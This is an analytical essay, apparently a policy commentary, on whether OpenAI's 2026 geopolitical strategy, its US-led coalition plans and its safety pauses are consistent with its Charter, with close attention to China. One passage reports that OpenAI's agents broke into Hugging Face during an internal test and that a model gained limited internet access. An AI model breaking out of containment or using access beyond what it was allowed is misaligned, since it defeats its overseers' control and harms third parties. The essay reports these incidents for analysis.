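On this reading, the best argument for the strategy is that the alternative might be worse. If China's government had the best models and the most chips, it could pressure other countries with little fear of the response. A strong American industry makes that less likely, and partner countries can choose among several American suppliers. At the launch of OpenAI for Countries, the company said its democratic principles would "discourage the concentration of power". Altman made a more personal version of the argument in an April 2026 blog post, comparing AGI to a "ring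 of power". His solution, quoted in Euronews (2026), is to share the technology broadly "and for no one to have the ring".

But sharing access to AI is different from sharing control of it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman's April principles focus on equipping users with AGI and don't present competing providers as an alternative to concentration. If a billion people rely on one company's model, each can do more, but the company gains influence over all of them. OpenAI for Countries adds to this influence because OpenAI keeps the weights. It also increases the US government's influence, because a partner that depends on American chips and models has more to lose in a dispute.

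The automation of AI research could concentrate power further. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. Altman and Pachocki expect automated AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. If they are right, a company with more computing power can run more AI researchers and improve its models faster than its rivals. OpenAI's campaign for compute would then affect more than its market share. Altman and Pachocki reject a future in which "a small number of institutions control most of the capability".

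If the aim is to stop China from dominating, rough parity would be enough, because each side could resist the other. But the first principle in OpenAI's 2025 security paper is to "extend and maintain" its technology leadership, which goes beyond parity. One can defend a larger lead by arguing that Americans would use it better, but that is a claim about the character of the US government and needs separate evidence.

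Altman has accepted the general point. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), he told the Council in September 2026 that no "person or company or country" should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. That must include the United States, yet nothing in the strategy would stop an American administration that tried. If the US government refused a licence, the partner country couldn't appeal to anyone outside that government, and OpenAI would have to break the law to ignore the refusal.

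There is no public proof that a customer has used OpenAI's models to seize or entrench power, so nobody can show that OpenAI has broken the literal promise. The risk is highest in the UAE, where no independent body can stop the security services, and on the Pentagon's classified networks, where OpenAI sees only part of what users do. The most helpful evidence would be independent auditors' reports on what government customers use the models for, and a practical demonstration that a partner could leave OpenAI without shutting down important services. Such a demonstration would also count in OpenAI's favour on a broader reading of the Charter, because OpenAI's power over its partners is easier to accept if they can leave.

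### Whether a lead buys time

The Charter's concern about a late race without time for safety can support arguments for or against the strategy. American developers with a nine-month lead over Chinese ones could spend six months on testing and still release first, but if the two were level, the same six months would give China the lead. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* provides another argument for staying ahead, saying that the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. A laboratory that fell behind would be studying less dangerous systems than the ones others were building.

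However, a lead allows time for extra testing only if someone is willing to give up part of it. Each month of extra testing uses up a month of the lead, so a company whose first principle is to extend the lead will find it hard to stop and test. The lead may also be too short to allow much testing. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Such scores don't translate directly into months, but a small gap leaves little room for a long pause.

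OpenAI also can't use the American lead over China to slow down on its own. If it is nine months ahead of DeepSeek but only three weeks ahead of Anthropic, it would still lose first place by pausing for six months. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that AI companies often cite China as the reason they can't slow down, although the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by competing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An agreement among American companies would relieve much of this pressure without any concession from Beijing.

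OpenAI has acted better so far than its security paper would suggest. Fortune reports that Pachocki signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July 2026. In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, the company said it would slow its model development. WAMC's *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Mia Glaese as "very supportive" of finding a way to a broader slowdown or pause. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. Pachocki has argued that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* puts the extra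 computing OpenAI devotes to safety monitoring at 20%.

These sacrifices are evidence against the view that OpenAI will always put competition first. But OpenAI made them after failures in its own containment, when carrying on as before would have been hard to justify. A stronger test is whether a company slows down before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic said in November that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic was not responding to a specific security incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

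OpenAI is still pursuing the goal that would speed up the race most. Fortune reports that in September OpenAI claimed "strong progress" towards building, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would choose its own research questions. OpenAI argues that it needs such a system to solve alignment. This may be true, but the system would also make OpenAI's models more capable. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* finds that OpenAI's call for an international body able to slow development sits "somewhat awkwardly" beside its own goals.

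On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles:

- "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people"
- "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place"

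OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and has published how its own scores changed over time. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants the first safety check to focus on whether people can monitor a model, but leaves open the first threshold and how to pass the check. OpenAI's main argument for common rules is that its own pause hurt it competitively.

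Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, is right that a threshold without a number can't stop anyone yet. But he is too dismissive when he calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, because a company that has endorsed limits in public will find it harder to oppose a specific one. OpenAI would prove its commitment by accepting a limit that held it back while a competitor gained ground. So far it has shown only that it will accept delays of days or weeks.

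### A safety-conscious Chinese project

The promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival is the most demanding part of the Charter. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited this promise as one way it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The promise would be hardest to keep if the rival were Chinese.

A Chinese laboratory could one day have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, well before OpenAI. If it published its safety tests and admitted foreign inspectors, it would seem to be safety-conscious. Whether it was also "value-aligned" would depend on what the phrase means. If it means wanting AGI to benefit humanity, the laboratory could qualify. If it means a commitment to democracy, no company that has to obey the Chinese Communist Party could qualify, however careful its engineers were. The Charter does not mention democracy,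 but OpenAI's 2025 launch announcement made respect for "democratic processes and human rights" a part of AI safety. By that definition, the laboratory might be neither safety-conscious nor value-aligned.

Today's Chinese companies would have trouble passing the safety test anyway. Hajdari reports that Chinese models must pass government reviews before release but that the rules don't cover later changes, and that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training. American chip controls are presumably part of the reason for that shortage, so by supporting them OpenAI helped maintain a restriction that makes a Chinese developer less likely to meet its own conditions.

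OpenAI wouldn't need an export licence to stop competing, though its investors, landlords and military customers would object. It would need US government permission to assist the Chinese laboratory with model weights or unpublished methods, and would almost certainly not get it. Export controls generally don't cover published research, so OpenAI could still help by publishing its safety work for everyone.

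A joint project is more plausible. If an international body with Chinese members ran or supervised the last stage of development, OpenAI could assist it with the approval of the governments involved. The second of the three endgames Altman described to his staff in October was a merger of the leading laboratories. It could take this form, although nothing suggests he meant to include Chinese laboratories.

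The promise also has a more general weakness, which is easy to overlook in the Chinese case. It applies only when a rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are roughly level, each can say the condition isn't met, and all three keep competing. The promise would work best when one project was far ahead, but then there would be less of a race to stop. OpenAI has not said publicly how it would judge who was ahead, or announced that it is considering applying the promise to any rival, American or Chinese.

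### From a coalition to a global community

In June 2023, Altman asked China to help shape AI safety rules and planned to open-source more models as part of OpenAI's safety efforts, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023). By March 2025, the company was asking the US government for global bans on Chinese-aligned AI infrastructure. Neither the launch announcement for OpenAI for Countries nor the security paper that followed in May proposed a body that China could join.

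OpenAI returned to the idea of a global body in 2026, but its statements differ on China's place in it:

| Date | What OpenAI proposed | China's place |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | A global body that the United States would lead, modelled on the IAEA | A member |
| 8 June | An international organisation that could slow frontier development | Not mentioned |
| 1 July | A US-led forum to set standards and share the technology | Open, on paper, to nations that follow the rules |
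| 15 July | A US-led framework "built on democratic values" | Not mentioned |
| 21 September | Common measures and incident reports, through a network of safety institutes | Not specified |
| 23 September | Standards that let countries compare evidence and check compliance | In the room, as a permanent member of the Security Council |

The change between May and July is the most striking, because Lehane made both statements. Claims Journal reports that by May OpenAI had already raised in Washington the idea of linking safety institutes. Two months later, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* of a "global democratic AI stack" that would give "the good guys" the tools they need, and did not mention China. He was writing mainly about American legislation, which may explain the omission. Still, a Chinese official who read both texts could reasonably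 wonder which one described OpenAI's plan.

US-China diplomacy gave OpenAI a better opening in September. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address* (Curi, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier had just discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of serious AI incidents. OpenAI then published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which recommends shared measures for classifying such incidents, whether they happen in tests or after release. One section is headed "The United States should lead". Capelouto reports that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Semafor the next day that she was "cautiously optimistic" about the two countries working together on AI.

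OpenAI has only partly followed through. In October, a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). OpenAI has also published its perplexity scores, which both Chinese and American developers can use. But it has not announced a safety agreement with any Chinese company, and it continues to promote "U.S.-built" AI through OpenAI for Countries. A company can't create a treaty, and the two governments are responsible for part of the delay. OpenAI could, however, publish a method for reporting incidents jointly with a Chinese laboratory, which would require much less diplomacy and need not reveal how its models work.

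Supporters of the coalition can point out that global institutions have often started small. In 1947, 23 countries signed a trade agreement that eventually grew into the World Trade Organization. China found the organization's rules useful enough to negotiate for 15 years before joining in 2001. A group of democracies could similarly agree on how to test AI models, show that the tests work, and then invite other countries to join. Waiting for China and the United States to agree on everything first might leave the world with no rules.

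The comparison also shows what could go wrong. Fifteen years is far too long if AI companies expect to automate their own research by 2028. OpenAI's coalition also began as a plan to stay ahead of authoritarian states, whereas the trade agreement did not exist to keep China behind. It is hard to bring a country into a coalition whose founders describe that country as the main threat. The IAEA, OpenAI's favourite model, was never simply an American-led coalition, because the Soviet Union was a founding member and sat on its board.

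In July 2026 China launched its own international AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. Its 29 founding countries include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia but no major Western democracy. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, an offer that resembles the education side of OpenAI for Countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, Brookings, 2026) discusses the launch and the season's other meetings. American diplomacy has also hardened. Hajdari cites a Reuters report that in the same month the US secretary of state sent a cable telling diplomats to argue against "AI sovereignty" and to describe building rival AI systems from scratch as a waste of resources. OpenAI didn't write the cable, but it has tied its idea of a global community to the US government.

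Some specialists think a rivalry between blocs needn't prevent agreement on safety. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable that the two governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years, from May 2024 until after the presidents' summit of May 2026. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, was more worried about the rivalry itself. When he left the company in October 2024, he wrote that a "zero-sum mentality" towards autocracies makes developers more likely to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of an attack on Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips come from. He wanted Western countries to find ways to develop AI that others would not see as a threat.

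The conditions of membership will probably determine whether OpenAI's coalition grows into the global community that OpenAI promised or remains a bloc. If China could join by accepting inspections and reporting incidents, that growth would be possible. If members had to share democratic values, China could not join under its present government, and the most important safety agreement would have to be made outside the coalition. OpenAI has described the coalition both ways within a few weeks. It should say which it means, and preferably propose rules that the United States would also have to obey.

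### Newer principles beside the old ones

OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, but it increasingly refers to other documents. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that five core principles guide its work, meaning Altman's list from April. The Charter's own page still describes it as the set of principles OpenAI uses to carry out its mission. The overlap is close on some subjects and slight on others:

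| Commitment in the Charter | Closest later wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Use influence over AGI for the benefit of all | "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (June 2026) | More emphasis on access to a product |
| Avoid enabling uses that unduly concentrate power | Resist power "in the hands of the few" (April 2026) | Little, and the new wording is broader |
| Stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it | "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" (April 2026) | No duty to stop competing |
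| Create a global community | "a US-led international forum" (July 2026) | One country leads, and access depends on following the rules |

The promise to step aside is still in the Charter, and Delaware requires OpenAI to use the Charter's principles, so Euronews goes a little too far in reading the April list as the end of that promise. But the reading is understandable. In the post with the list, Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He explained why OpenAI must be ready to update its positions, but not why the list leaves out the company's most specific safety promise.

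The new wording on collaboration suits a close race better than the old promise because it covers several developers working together, while the old promise depends on a single leader. The phrase "before proceeding further" also implies a pause, but Altman doesn't say what would trigger one, even as roughly as the Charter does with its two-year estimate. OpenAI could have kept the old promise and added this wording to it.

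### Application, reinterpretation or partial abandonment

One can read the strategy as the Charter applied to a changed world. In 2018 OpenAI had no popular product, and few governments treated AI as a matter of national power. On this reading, the coalition is a way to pursue broad benefit now that rival states want the same technology, and the recent pauses show that safety still matters to the company. This is a fair account of much of the work on access, since training teachers or hosting a model for a health service needs no new interpretation of the Charter.

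Other parts of the strategy keep the Charter's ideas but change their meaning. In 2018, "technical leadership" meant OpenAI's own leadership and was a means to an end. By 2025 it belonged to "OpenAI and the United States" together and had become a principle in its own right. The global community also became a coalition with a leader. Suppose it became clear that trying to extend the American lead made a safety agreement with China less likely. A company applying the Charter would give up the larger lead. If OpenAI kept pursuing it, the lead would have become a goal in itself, and the strategy would be reinterpreting the Charter.

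The third reading, that OpenAI has abandoned the Charter in part, rests mainly on the promise to stop and assist. OpenAI has left the promise out of its newer principles, has made it harder for a Chinese project to qualify, and has never publicly explained how it would apply to an American one. Critics are more suspicious because the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, as Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, is among those who say it gave up its original purpose for commercial success, as Ma (2024) notes in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*.

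Some former employees doubt that the Charter ever restrained the company much. In April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that OpenAI would violate its mission if the nonprofit lost control. One of them, Todor Markov, who had by then moved to Anthropic, wrote that the Charter had been a smoke screen for attracting idealistic staff. His view is hard to test, because outsiders can observe little about a promise concerning the last stage of AGI development until that stage arrives.

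The strategy as a whole seems best described as a reinterpretation of the Charter. The work on access fits the first reading, and the promise to stop and assist comes closest to the third. OpenAI could still show otherwise by clarifying whether the promise remains in force, who would decide that a rival qualifies, and whether a Chinese or international project could qualify. Delaware's attorney general, who represents the mission's beneficiaries, has good reason to ask about these points.
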